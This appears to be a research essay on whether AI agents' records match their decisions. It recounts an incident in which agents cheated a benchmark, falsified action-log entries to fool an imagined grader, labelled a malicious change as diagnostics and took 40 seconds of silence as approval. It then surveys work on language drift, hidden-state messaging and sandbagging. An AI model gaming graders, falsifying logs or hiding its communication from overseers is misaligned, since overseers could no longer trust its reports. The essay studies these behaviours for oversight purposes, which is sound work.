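The agents mainly wanted to mislead a reviewer that did not exist. Within hours of the board's creation, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. But they had read the paper that introduced the benchmark, and concluded that a model would read the record of their actions to check that they had reached the answer in the intended way. OpenAI had not included that check. According to the investigators, agents could have submitted the answers and received full marks. Instead,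 they spent days looking for ways to pass the check they expected.

At least 20 percent of the agents showed clear interest in altering their records. Under a looser definition used earlier in the investigation, the figure was around half. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained falsified entries, and all the falsifications the investigators found were small tests.

The agents also changed how they worked to suit the grader they imagined. They believed that seeing a shortcut answer even once would disqualify them, so they warned newcomers not to look and called those who had already looked "poisoned". The recruiter who told a colleague that its score was already lost was relying on this mistaken belief. Power calls it colonization when work is reshaped to suit an audit, and that happened here even though the audit was imaginary.

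The agents showed much less interest in disguising their written reasoning, although a grader with the full transcript could have read that too. Wijk and colleagues searched for agents that planned to manipulate their reasoning and found none. One possible explanation is that OpenAI tries not to train on written reasoning, so models may have learned to ignore the possibility that a grader reads it. Another is that the agents based their idea of the grader on the benchmark paper. The researchers could not tell which explanation was right. Their search could also have missed agents that disguised their reasoning successfully, since these might leave no sign of it in the text.

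Some agents altered entries in the action log, and their own written reasoning revealed it. This reversed the usual relationship, in which auditors check agents' text against the log. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Cotra describes transcripts in which an agent wrote that it was about to falsify an entry, an entry that made no sense followed, and the agent then wrote that the attempt had worked.

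The agents were trying to fool an automated grader, but Cotra (2026) points out in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that their methods affected the same transcripts a human might review. Cotra also thinks the agents could easily have focused on deceiving people if the paper had described human reviewers. That is an untested guess about what the same model would do in a different situation.

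### Why investigators struggled to read the board

The format was part of the difficulty. Each message was a folder name with a maximum length, so agents packed a sender, a recipient, a time, a task number and several abbreviated points into one string without spaces. They also split files into hundreds or thousands of pieces, and these pieces made up about 87 percent of the 1.2 million entries on the board. The investigators identified nearly 5,900 files and decoded about 4,500, but inspected far fewer.

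The missing context was a bigger problem. The board's founder began with a request for help that named its task and added that there was "no consumer". It meant that no other part of the program used the faulty part's output, so the fault could never reveal the answer. A human would struggle to work that out from the message, but other agents often seemed to understand such messages immediately. The investigators suggest this was because the agents were copies of the same or similar models doing the same or similar tasks.

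The board was a working record, and nobody had written it to help outsiders reconstruct events. The investigators initially thought "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, was a stage of a joint project. On their third visit to OpenAI, they learned that it was part of an agent's name. Garfinkel's clinic files had also made sense mainly to people who already knew the staff and the routines.

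The investigators learned most of what they eventually understood by linking messages to transcripts. Their early collection of about 285 transcripts covered only around 30 percent of the activity on the board. After OpenAI supplied a much larger set, they took 100 random messages and looked for the agent that had written each one. They found the exact action for 93 and a likely author for six more. Until then, they could not follow a project from the first suggestion through the assignments to the result. A company that stored every message but not the transcripts would have a nearly complete record of what the agents told one another, but little evidence of what those messages led them to do.

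### Analysts that adopted the agents' point of view

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and the investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises. They therefore relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to search, classify and summarize the material. These agents produced well over a thousand pages. The investigators checked what they could, but the original transcripts were hard to interpret and the summaries were often unclear too.

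The investigators found that the analysts often accepted the perspective of the agent they were reviewing. One analyst summarized the case of the malicious change labelled as diagnostics without making clear that the change was malicious and the label deceptive. When the investigators had another analyst review the case, it suggested that the first summary might have *overstated* the problem, because the agent had obtained the board's approval and may have thought the code's owner had approved as well.

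The board's approval came from other agents involved in the attack, so it did not settle whether the action was legitimate. The second analyst nevertheless treated it as reassuring. An auditor who reasons this way can read every message correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion about what happened.

Other mistakes were simpler. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two collections of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified entries, which the investigators found on their second-to-last day.

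GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, running about 5 percent of the agents involved. The investigators did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they acknowledge that their method would not have protected them if it had lied. They could not realistically have done without it, because people could not have read so much material in the time available. According to *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Zvi, 2026), Greenblatt's main conclusion was that good methods for understanding or overseeing large groups of agents don't yet exist.

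### What the investigation could not establish

The report's evidence about causes is weaker than that of the experiments that changed messages and reran the decision, because the report includes no replayed decisions. About 95 percent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI withdrew after the incident, and the investigators had no access to it. The agent that accepted the veto on the email might have dropped the idea anyway. AI analysts read the transcripts and estimated how much each message changed what each reader did. By their estimates, a small share of messages had most of the influence.

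The same applies to the agents' stated reasons. Of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment, 97 showed interest in information about the grader or access to it, while only 21 mentioned helping peers or the group. These figures come from a quick classification that the investigators did not check closely. One agent reasoned that the attack was outside its task, but that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Nobody knows whether it would have stopped if its peers had not been involved.

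OpenAI also limited what the investigators could study and publish. The investigators concentrated on July 7 to 13 and answered seven agreed questions, which did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or how agents later broke into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove non-public information and allowed only 30 verbatim passages of reasoning, so many others are paraphrased. The investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that a wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some drafting and redaction decisions.

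Critics replied that an investigation on these terms is not independent, because the company chose the period, could edit the result, and can decide whom to invite next time. Some also argued that the investigators could not explain how the cooperation began because they had almost no records from before July 7. Agents had used other unsanctioned boards since May, and OpenAI had wiped one of them the day before it approved new experiments. These are strong objections to any claim about why the behaviour arose or how common it is. They matter less for the individual cases, which show that agents could follow a veto and could also fail to check a signature.

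Another objection is that the benchmark was unusual. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way, and agents with hopeless tasks have more reason to cheat than agents doing ordinary office work. The case is therefore a poor guide to how often a company's agents would falsify records. It better shows which records agents kept accurate and which they tried to change once they had decided to cheat.

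### How the four predictions fared

The incident supports the prediction that records drift even when agents only believe that someone grades them. It counts against the claim that stated reasons should drift more than records of actions, which are easier to check. These agents tampered with the log but left their reasoning candid, probably because they expected the grader to read only the log. Their beliefs about what the grader would read mattered more than how easily someone could check each record. But the agents tampered deliberately over a few days, and nobody was rewarding their explanations, so the incident doesn't test the slower effects of training.

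Messages that colleagues had to act on were mostly useful and often corrected, as the argument from necessary communication predicts. But the most important claim on the board, that a strict grader would read the records, was false. Agents repeated it for days, and the whole effort depended on it. They had little chance of discovering the mistake, because each agent's run ended when it submitted an answer, and no agent told the others its score. Necessary communication can correct a false message only if the group learns the consequences of believing it.

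The two approval cases fit the prediction. The agent that wanted to send an email waited for an answer and got an objection with a reason. The other agent allowed 40 seconds for a reply, got none, and treated the silence as permission. Two cases are too few to test the more specific prediction that reviewers with real power find more faults.

The evidence on shorthand is the weakest. The messages were extremely compressed, and the length limit gave agents a strong reason to be brief. But the messages were already compressed on the first evening, so the board doesn't show language that started out clear becoming compressed with use. Agents added new conventions over the following days, including personal mailboxes. One agent's reasoning shows that it copied the mailbox idea from another agent because the main list had become too long to read comfortably.

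## Will agents keep talking to each other in readable language?

An audit trail of messages is useful only while people can read them. *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* (2025) reports that mainstream agent systems rely mainly on natural language, but argues that it suits agents badly. Agents' wording could drift until outsiders misread it, or agents could stop using words and pass each other internal numerical states.

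### How training changes what words mean

Language drift is a model's gradual departure from ordinary human usage. It appeared in early experiments that rewarded agents for the results of their conversations. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained agents to bargain over books, hats and balls that the two sides valued differently. The agents learned to imitate 5,808 human negotiations, then practised against each other and earned points for good deals. When both agents learned from this practice, their language diverged from human language.

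This happens because the reward depends on the deal, so odd wording doesn't lower the reward if the partner learns to interpret it. Lewis and colleagues therefore froze one agent, which forced the other to use language that its partner had learned from people. They also made the learning agent imitate human dialogues again after every four reward updates. It could then bargain with people, few of whom seemed to notice that it was a machine. But some agents used readable English to mislead, feigning interest in a worthless item so that they could later give it up as a concession.

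*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) measured the drift. One model translated French picture captions into English, and a second translated that English into German. Training rewarded the first model when its English helped the second produce the right German. The scores below range from 0 to 100 and measure overlap with human translations.

| Training | English message | German result |
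|---|---|---|
| None beyond ordinary translation | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Only the second model learns | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both learn, rewarded for the German | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Added reward for fluent English | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| Added rewards for fluency and for matching the picture | 23.7 | 27.9 |

When only the German text was rewarded, the task score rose while the English score fell by more than half. One model wrote "punk" in 15 of 35 captions where a human translator had written "child", yet in the printed examples its partner still correctly wrote *Kind*. The messages didn't get shorter. The first model repeated itself so much that the researchers had to cap the length. The earlier prediction about shorthand therefore covers only one form of drift.

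The reward for fluency restored much of the English but didn't tie it to the right meaning. Lee and colleagues point out that a pair of models could use a perfect sentence about democracy to mean two elephants and a lion. Also rewarding English that matched the picture helped keep the meaning right. The German was best with both extra rewards, so making the messages readable didn't reduce performance in this experiment.

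Drift would be harder for an overseer to notice in text that is fluent and true. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) reports such a case, using a game in which a speaker describes one of two pictures and a listener has to pick it out. In one version, the speaker could only choose among captions that people had written for the right picture. As more parts of the speaker and listener networks learned together, the listener's success rose from 88 to 96 percent, but human listeners' success with the speaker's messages fell from 92 to 88 percent.

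In one round, the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. A person could only have guessed which picture was meant, but the trained listener picked the right one. The pair had apparently given the sentence a private meaning, perhaps that the hat was yellow or that the picture was darker. Lazaridou and colleagues call this pragmatic drift. The reviewer's stock phrases in the release example could also turn into private signals, and checking their grammar and accuracy would not reveal the change.

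Their main remedy was to freeze the part of the speaker that produces sentences and train the speaker only to choose among them. They also tried a fixed listener trained on human captions, which raised one speaker's success with people from 81 to 86 percent. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) alternates task training with imitation, starting from a model trained on human data. All these remedies keep part of the system close to human usage while the rest learns.

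### Are today's language models drifting?

The early experiments used small networks with little knowledge of language, so they demonstrate a mechanism but don't establish that it will operate in current models. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) studied modern language models trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. They describe mild drift that users already notice, such as the style nicknamed "Claudish", in which a Claude model writes "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" to mean that only owners can merge.

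They define the drift of a model π as

LD(π) = average over prompts *x* of D(P(· | *x*) ‖ π(· | *x*))

Drift from human language can be measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what people would write in response to a prompt, including both reasoning and answer, and what the model writes. It is large when the model gives little probability to things people often write. Sullivan and Koller prove that reinforcement learning that rewards only the answer sets no upper limit on this drift, because the reward ignores the reasoning. Training a model to imitate fixed examples does set a limit.

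Sullivan and Koller also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, and conclude that models may have to sacrifice readable reasoning for performance. The proof supports this less than it seems to, because the drift measure also counts changes in the answers. People sometimes answer wrongly, so a model that reasoned in perfect English and almost never made a mistake would have a very high drift score. They acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers, but reply that on problems people can't solve, right answers after human-like wrong reasoning would show that the words had changed meaning. But a model could also write correct reasoning in ordinary words, and the measure would still count this as drift if people rarely reason that way.

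They trained three small models on school mathematics, then tested how readable the reasoning was by asking other models to guess each answer from part of it, without seeing the question. For the two models that had to learn largely new skills, reinforcement learning produced less readable reasoning than imitation did. The third could already solve many of the problems, and its reasoning was about equally readable either way. The reasoning was also harder to follow for copies of the same starting model that had gone through separate reinforcement runs, which suggests that each run changes the reasoning in a different way. A company's agents often share one trained model, so they could understand one another while a monitor from a different training run could not.

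These experiments covered written reasoning, and there is less evidence about messages between language-model agents that train together. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists hypotheses about how such messages change, including more formal treaty language, more use of foreign languages and more encoding errors.

Models also don't need special training to write text that people find hard to read. In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) told models to compress documents and that the result didn't need to be readable to people. The models mixed languages, symbols and emoji. University students answered questions about the compressed passages less accurately than questions about the originals, while Gemini 3.1 Pro remained highly accurate. Other models could often read the text too,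 though not equally well. A DeepSeek model kept 96 percent of its usual accuracy when GPT-5.4 had compressed the text, but only 74 percent when Kimi had.

This kind of shorthand is a smaller problem for auditors than a private meaning. It draws on symbols and languages that many models know, so another model can often translate it. The abbreviations on the agents' message board in July also became clearer once investigators had the context. When the meaning is private, as with "Mike has a hat", a translator would get the words right and still miss what the listener understood.

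*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes a safeguard that has agents apply terms to the same events, certifies the terms on which they rarely disagree, and repeats the test later to detect drift. Restricting fine-tuned language models to certified terms reduced disagreement by 51 percent. But two agents that both used "approved" to mean "hold the release" would pass the test. To protect an audit trail, the test would have to include a person, or a model that uses the terms as people do.

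### Sending internal states in place of words

Before a language model writes each token, it computes a hidden state, a list of thousands of numbers, and uses it to calculate how likely each possible next token is. Writing down one token discards the information about the alternatives. In latent communication, agents send each other hidden states instead of text.

Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, describe a system called Interlat. A sender agent writes a plan for a task, and the software collects the hidden state behind each token. A small trained network, the adapter, converts these states into a form the receiver agent can use. The software then inserts them between two markers in the receiver's input, in place of the plan's text.

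The receiver has to learn to use such messages. Its training rewards good actions and responding differently to the right message than to one from another task. Another training term keeps its behaviour close to what the written plan would produce. Hidden states are introduced gradually, with early messages mixing them with ordinary word representations. Success on new tasks fell from 65 to 21 percent without this gradual introduction, and to 4 percent without the adapter.

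In a second version, the sender learns to produce a short series of hidden states without writing a plan. The table shows success rates for a 7-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks.

| What the receiver gets | Familiar tasks | New tasks | Time to produce the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 62.1% | 62.2% | – |
| No message, but trained on written plans | 67.1% | 64.9% | Not reported |
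| Full series of hidden states | 70.5% | 65.4% | 9.19 seconds |
| Eight hidden states, trained sender | 66.4% | 60.5% | 0.20 seconds |

The full series beat the baseline trained on written plans by about 3 points on familiar tasks, but by only half a point on new ones, which is less than the variation between runs. With a much smaller model, the advantage on new tasks was larger, at 57.5 percent against the baseline's 50.8. On a mathematics benchmark, Interlat scored 36.9 percent overall, below the written-plan baseline's 38.4, but it scored slightly higher than the baseline on the hardest problems.

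Du and colleagues report a speed-up of up to 24 times, from 9.19 to 0.39 seconds, when Interlat's full-length messages are shortened to eight states. Sending the plan as text would probably take about as long as sending the full-length message, because the sender writes out the plan in both cases, but Du and colleagues didn't time this. The shorter messages worked less well, and on new tasks even the trained eight-state messages did no better than sending nothing. The short version also leaves no written plan to store for auditors.

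### How much more can a hidden state carry?

*Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) surveys eighteen works on latent communication and gives the usual argument for it. A token from a vocabulary of *V* tokens carries at most log₂ *V* bits, or about 15 to 17. A hidden state often contains at least 4,096 numbers of 32 bits each, and Liu puts its raw capacity at more than 40,000 bits. That is over a thousand times as much per step as a token carries.

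This comparison measures storage size, which can exceed the amount of useful information stored. A photograph of a page takes up far more space than the text on it but may contain no extra information for the reader. A written message also has many tokens, and a thousand of them could carry about 15,000 bits. A model computes its hidden states from text that it has read or written. If the receiver is a copy of the same model and has all that text, it could compute the same states itself, although receiving them may save computation.

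Liu agrees that a richer representation isn't necessarily more useful, since a larger message can harm a receiver that misinterprets it. In the causal audit described earlier, Zhang and Emu found that more than half of one model's gain remained when the message was about a different problem. They also cite work in which compressed internal states matched or outperformed complete ones on several benchmarks. The case for latent communication therefore depends on measured gains in speed and accuracy, which are much smaller than a thousandfold.

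### Words for overseers and internal states for the work

Developers can use different channels for different purposes. Liu describes a hybrid that the field has converged on, in which agents use natural language for final answers and justifications that people need to check, and latent communication for signals to each other.

At the payments company, the reviewer would send the manager a block of numbers, and the manager would decide whether to release the software. The manager would then write a paragraph telling the engineer that the tests had passed and the reviewer had approved. Meyer and Rowan described this structure, in which outsiders get a readable account while the work goes on elsewhere. The motive is different here, because the engineers who build the system want speed and may have no wish to impress anyone.

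The account may still be true after the split, but the agents' need to communicate no longer keeps it accurate, because no agent needs to act on it. Only the overseer reads it, and if training rewards it at all, the reward will probably depend on whether the overseer finds it convincing. The need to communicate would still keep the facts accurate in the hidden states, but the overseer can't read those.

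An auditor could still move the deadline, rerun the whole team and check whether the written justification changes with the decision. It would be much harder to find out which agent had introduced the deadline's influence, or whether another agent had objected.

The hybrid system in *HyLaT* (Mou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the content differently. Agents exchange their explanations and reasoning as six internal states per turn and write only their answers and commitments in words. In debates between three agents based on a model with 1 billion parameters, the hybrid used 72 tokens and took 1.5 seconds per question, compared with 505 tokens and 5.5 seconds for a text-only system trained on the same data. Its average accuracy was 57.8 percent, compared with 58.4 percent for the text-only system. This is a fairer comparison than Interlat's speed-up, and it shows a substantial saving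 with little loss of accuracy, at least for a small model on short questions.

HyLaT gives the overseer a verdict without reasons, and the overseer can see that they are missing. Liu's arrangement gives the overseer reasons that may have played no part in the exchange, and these could create confidence that the verdict alone would not. Liu recommends tying the written statement to the hidden message, both cryptographically and in meaning. An auditor needs to know whether the words describe the hidden message correctly, but cryptography can show only that the stored numbers are the ones the agent sent.

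### What keeps agents using words

The strongest practical reason for agents to keep using readable language is that companies mix models from different suppliers. Interlat needs access to hidden states, which suppliers of closed models usually don't provide. Models also differ in size and internal layout, so one model can't simply read another's states. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) argues that mixed systems need standard protocols as they grow, and every language model can already read text.

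Sharing internal states between different models is becoming easier. Du and colleagues trained a Llama model to use states from a Qwen model, and it did slightly better than a Llama model that used Llama states. *StateBridge* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) converts a sender's states with a mathematical rotation that needs no training, and tests this on four models from two families. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) extends the idea to models that don't write from left to right.

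Latent messages aren't always faster, either. Liu gives the condition for a saving as

*t*(saved) > *t*(setup) + *S*/*B* + *t*(align) + *t*(inject)

*S* is the size of the message and *B* is the speed of the connection, so *S*/*B* is the time needed to send the message. The other terms on the right cover starting the transfer, converting the states and inserting them into the receiver. The transfer may take almost no time on one machine. Text can be quicker over a slow network or for a short message.

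Readable language also makes debugging easier. Internal states left over from another session can affect an agent's later decisions without leaving a readable trace, so an engineer investigating a bad release may have nowhere to start. Training data is another reason to keep using language, because models have learned from vast amounts of human writing and can understand another agent's sentences without an adapter.

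Human colleagues and rules do less to keep agents' messages to each other readable than it might seem. An engineer who works with the agents needs to understand what they tell her, and a regulator may demand an explanation for each decision. A hybrid system can satisfy both by giving them written answers and justifications while its agents exchange hidden states with each other. Only a rule that covers the messages agents act on would keep those messages readable.

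Liu still treats real-world deployment as an open problem and identifies no widely used product whose agents use latent communication. Some systems reuse a model's stored internal states to avoid processing the same text twice, but Liu distinguishes this from sending a new message. A company could use latent communication internally without announcing it. Companies that run many copies of their own model in their own data centres, including the leading AI developers, face the fewest obstacles.

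## Which designs keep the record tied to the decision?

Human records and agents' audit trails can both drift from the real decisions for several reasons, and fixing one cause can leave the others in place. For example, a log that agents can't edit exposes false claims about what they did but reveals little about why a reviewer approved a release. Researchers have tested most of the available designs on single models or on people, so the case for using them in teams of agents depends partly on which causes of drift they remove.

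### Records that the agents don't write

At the payments company, the surrounding software can record every command as it runs, so accurate recording takes almost no extra effort. But the log is useful only if nobody can change it unnoticed, and some agents falsified entries in their log during the July incident.

Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes a log format that makes later changes visible. Each entry contains a hash of the one before it. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a text, and changing a single character produces a different one. For entry *N*, the software stores

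previous hash(*N*) = SHA-256(entry *N* − 1)

where SHA-256 is a standard method of calculating hashes. Suppose the third of five entries records that the tests failed, and someone edits it so that they passed. Its hash no longer matches the one stored in the fourth entry. Correcting the fourth entry changes that entry's own hash, so the fifth no longer matches either. Someone who controls the whole file could still recalculate every later hash, so Sharif recommends keeping a final hash for each session in a separate system that allows only additions. Agents can also sign their entries. With signing, each entry takes about 2 milliseconds, and an agent that produces 10,000 entries a day needs 10 to 20 megabytes of storage.

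The checks take so little computing because they don't test whether an entry is true. Sharif's checking program confirms that each entry has the required fields, fits the chain and comes in the right order. In one of the draft's examples, the entry for an agent's approval of a £500 transfer gives a confidence of 0.97 and says two alternatives were considered. If the agent had made up both numbers, the chain would still preserve them unchanged.

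For privacy, the format also stores only a hash of the agent's written reasoning, so a company that wants to keep the text has to store it separately. An auditor can't recover deleted reasoning from the hash, and can only use it to check whether a text produced later is the original.

*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) comes closer to testing whether an entry is true, because it has several parties record the same work. The user's system records the request, the agent records its decisions and the tasks it delegates, and each tool records requests as they arrive, regardless of what the agent reports. If the worker agent reports running the tests but the test server has no record of a request, an auditor knows something is wrong.

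The architecture has two optional safeguards. Attestation provides evidence of which software produced a record and how it was configured. A transparency log registers the record, so that nobody can later deny it existed or show different versions to different auditors. An untrue statement can pass both. For example, a reviewer agent's message "I read every changed file" can have the correct sender and timestamp and remain unaltered, even though the agent opened only three of the ten files.

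The software already logs which files the reviewer opened, so builders can prevent that falsehood by filling in that part of the approval from the log and leaving the reviewer to write only its judgement. The reviewer may still have paid little attention to a file it opened, and the log can't show whether the Friday deadline influenced the approval.

Both proposals are Internet-Drafts, working documents for the organization that develops internet standards. They lapse after six months, and these versions expired in September and November 2026. Kuehlewind and Birkholz's design also depends on outside services keeping compatible records, so for now a company could most easily apply it to tools it runs itself.

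### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act will make some logging compulsory. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk AI systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the article, *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, lists the logs' purposes: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, monitoring it after it goes on the market, and monitoring its operation.

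The EU has postponed this requirement since Sharif's draft, which gives the date as August 2026. The amending law that postponed it, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, says the rules for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

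Article 12 requires companies to record events but not reasons. A company could therefore comply fully and still be unable to explain a decision, which would be means-ends decoupling. Technical standards might require more. Companies that follow the EU's harmonised standards are presumed to comply with the Act, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on how providers manage quality. Michael Power found that auditors tend to check management systems of this kind when they can't judge the work itself.

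### Deciding again from the written record

Before a release goes out, the payments company could remove the verdict from the written record, give the record to an agent that took no part in the work, and ask it to decide. If that agent reaches a different decision, the manager has to complete the record or reconsider. This check addresses the problem Garfinkel found in the clinic's files, which staff wrote for readers who already knew the case, by requiring the writer to include what an outsider needs.

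The test should expose some omitted causes. Suppose the test results and the review would lead a careful reader to wait, but the manager chose to release because of the Friday deadline. If the record leaves out the deadline, the fresh agent should decide to wait, and the mismatch with the manager's decision shows that something is missing.

A matching decision is weaker evidence. If the company releases 80 percent of its versions, a fresh agent that approved everything would match the manager 80 percent of the time without reading the record. The company should therefore also give fresh agents the record of a different release. In a hypothetical test, if they match the manager in 92 of 100 cases with the right record and in 78 with the wrong one, the contents of the right record account for about 14 of the matches.

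The test also has a serious weakness, because it checks only whether the stated reasons are enough to justify the decision, and faithfulness depends on whether they caused it. A manager that released because of the deadline could write a good case based on code quality, and a fresh agent might find it sufficient. A fresh copy of the same model would also share any general bias towards shipping on time. And if training rewarded managers for passing, they would learn to write whatever convinces the fresh agent.

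Some evidence from single models suggests that the test would find real faults. *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had models choose between options and cite evidence for their choice. In a sample of 100 replies from one trained model, 19 cited genuine evidence but chose the wrong option. In one of these, the model had to judge a claim that outsiders had influenced a policy decision. It cited an accurate statement that the decision had relied only on authorized evidence, then answered that the evidence supported the claim. Checking the citation's accuracy would not reveal this error, but a fresh agent that saw only the cited reason would probably have chosen differently.

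The test requires an extra decision each time and longer records. Short handover notes would often fail, since agents lose knowledge when they receive only another agent's brief account. The company might reasonably limit the test to decisions that are hard to reverse.

### An approval that can stop the release

The company can also set its publishing software to block any version that lacks a reviewer's approval. The approval should contain a hash of the version reviewed, so it lapses if the worker changes the code afterwards. Silence should never count as approval. In the July incident, an agent treated 40 seconds without a veto as permission, whereas publishing software built this way would have kept waiting for an approval.

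Under this rule, an objection changes what happens even if the manager ignores it, but the rule does not make the review careful. In the sepsis experiment, letting reviewers hold up any coder's work hardly improved the teams' results, while making one agent responsible for the whole system usually helped. The power to stop a release should therefore go to an agent that can run the complete software and whose task is to judge all of it.

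The company can test whether the reviewer uses this power by planting faults in test versions. If the reviewer approves 19 of 20 faulty versions, the rule is being followed but provides almost no protection. The rule also slows work, because some objections will be mistaken, and engineers under pressure will want a way around them. The company could let a named engineer overrule an objection, provided the reason is recorded. It should also track how often engineers do this, because if they overrule nearly every objection, the approval has become a formality again.

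### Swapping messages in a random sample

The blocking rule determines what happens after the reviewer objects, but it doesn't show why the reviewer approved. To find out, the company can borrow a method from researchers and routinely replay decisions with one thing changed.

Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 approval decisions a year, and someone outside the team later picks 100 of them at random. The company replays each one five times with the original messages, five times with the worker's test report reversed, and five times with the deadline removed from the reviewer's instructions. That makes 1,500 replays, or 15 percent of the number of original decisions. They should use less than 15 percent of the year's computing because each replay covers only the reviewer's step and not the work before it.

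As in the earlier example, the reversed reports test the receiver link, the missing deadline tests the sender link, and the unchanged replays show how often the verdict varies by chance.

Repeating the exercise every quarter, with about 25 sampled decisions each time, guards against the gradual drift that grows while nobody compares the rule with the work. Suppose reversing the test report changed the reviewer's usual verdict in 15 of 25 cases in spring but only 5 of 25 in summer. Chance would rarely produce so large a fall, so the reviewer probably relies less on the report than before. Chance could easily explain a fall from 15 to 12.

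Random sampling will mostly pick routine releases, so the company could add every emergency release, since there are few and they matter most. The company also has to save the complete state of each run before the decision. Some agents may behave more carefully if they recognize a replay as a test. The method's main limit is that it only finds causes somebody thought of changing. If nobody suspects that the reviewer favours code from one supplier, replays with a different deadline won't reveal it.

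### Removing rewards for convincing text

The designs so far detect a mismatch between the record and the decision after it has occurred. Builders can also remove some of the pressure that causes it, most simply by hiding written reasoning from the graders that determine rewards. This apparently helped at Google, although rewarding the wrong behaviour can make reasoning less revealing even when no grader reads it.

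The people who judge an agent's final report have to see it, because the report is part of the work. But the company can limit credit to the parts it can check against the log, such as which tests ran, and ignore how convincing the explanation sounds. Reports might become clumsier as a result, but that seems acceptable when the alternative is training agents to persuade the people who oversee them.

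Agents' ordinary reports already tend to be less open after the agent has cheated, which is when an auditor most needs disclosure. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested 44 model versions on tasks whose tests conflicted with the instructions. Agents mentioned the conflict in about 83 percent of their final reports when they had not cheated, but in only about 51 percent when they had. Versions that cheated more often also disclosed the conflict less often. Among agents that had not cheated, newer versions disclosed it more often than older ones, and Claude Opus 5 did so in all 60 of its reports.

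### Separate reports that earn rewards only for honesty

*How confessions can keep language models honest* (OpenAI, December 2025) describes a way to reward a model separately for good work and for an honest account of it. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second report, called a confession, after its answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, judges whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer.

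At the payments company, a worker trained this way might still write that all tests passed when it had run none. But it would earn a reward, and no penalty, for admitting this in its confession. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the method to an anonymous tip line where wrongdoers can report themselves, collect the reward and keep the proceeds of what they did.

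On tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4 percent of cases. This figure seems to be a share of all answers, including those that followed the instructions. If half of the answers had broken the instructions, the model would have failed to confess almost 9 percent of its violations.

Barak and colleagues argue that confessing honestly is usually an easier way to earn the confession reward than deceiving the second grader as well. In their example, a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a hard programming task and a 50 percent chance of tricking the first grader, so trying to trick it earns more reward on average. In the confession, a false denial might also succeed half of the time. But a model that cheated can point to the line of code where it did so, and the second grader can easily check this. As long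 as that grader accepts honest confessions more than half of the time, honesty earns more reward on average.

OpenAI tested this with a deliberately weak grader that was bad at counting. The model had to write text with an exact number of words in each sentence. It learned to write a number such as "(12)" after a sentence that did not have 12 words, and the grader increasingly accepted its answers. The same grader also scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly every failure.

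### What confessions leave out

The argument from ease depends on the agent having evidence to cite. An agent can easily show that it never ran a test. If a deadline influenced its judgement, though, it may have no evidence of this and may not be able to tell that it happened.

Two of Barak and colleagues' results suggest that this matters. In one test, models had a reason to answer badly on purpose, because a score above 50 percent would keep them from being deployed. After confession training, the models seemed to confess less on this test. Most of the apparent failures were borderline cases in which a model admitted giving wrong answers but did not explain that it was trying to stay under the limit. In other tests, which checked whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, a monitor that read confessions often did worse than one that read the model's written reasoning.

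Confessions are therefore better at exposing false statements and broken rules than at exposing omitted causes. They also follow a fixed structure, and Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model might answer every question honestly without mentioning a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

Models also sometimes confess to things they haven't done. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked models about traits that nobody had trained them to have. Llama-3.3-70B admitted to four such traits on 17.5 to 20 percent of the relevant questions, while two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5 percent. Even at a low rate, false confessions can outnumber true ones when violations are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 releases involve a violation and agents confess to nine of them, but also confess falsely in 2.5 percent of the other 990. The company would receive about 34 confessions, only nine of them true, and would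 need the action log to tell which were true.

OpenAI trains the same model to produce both answers and confessions, so each could affect the other. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids part of this problem by storing the honest reporter in a small set of extra weights. The software switches these weights off while the model does its normal work, so training the reporter can't change how the main model behaves.

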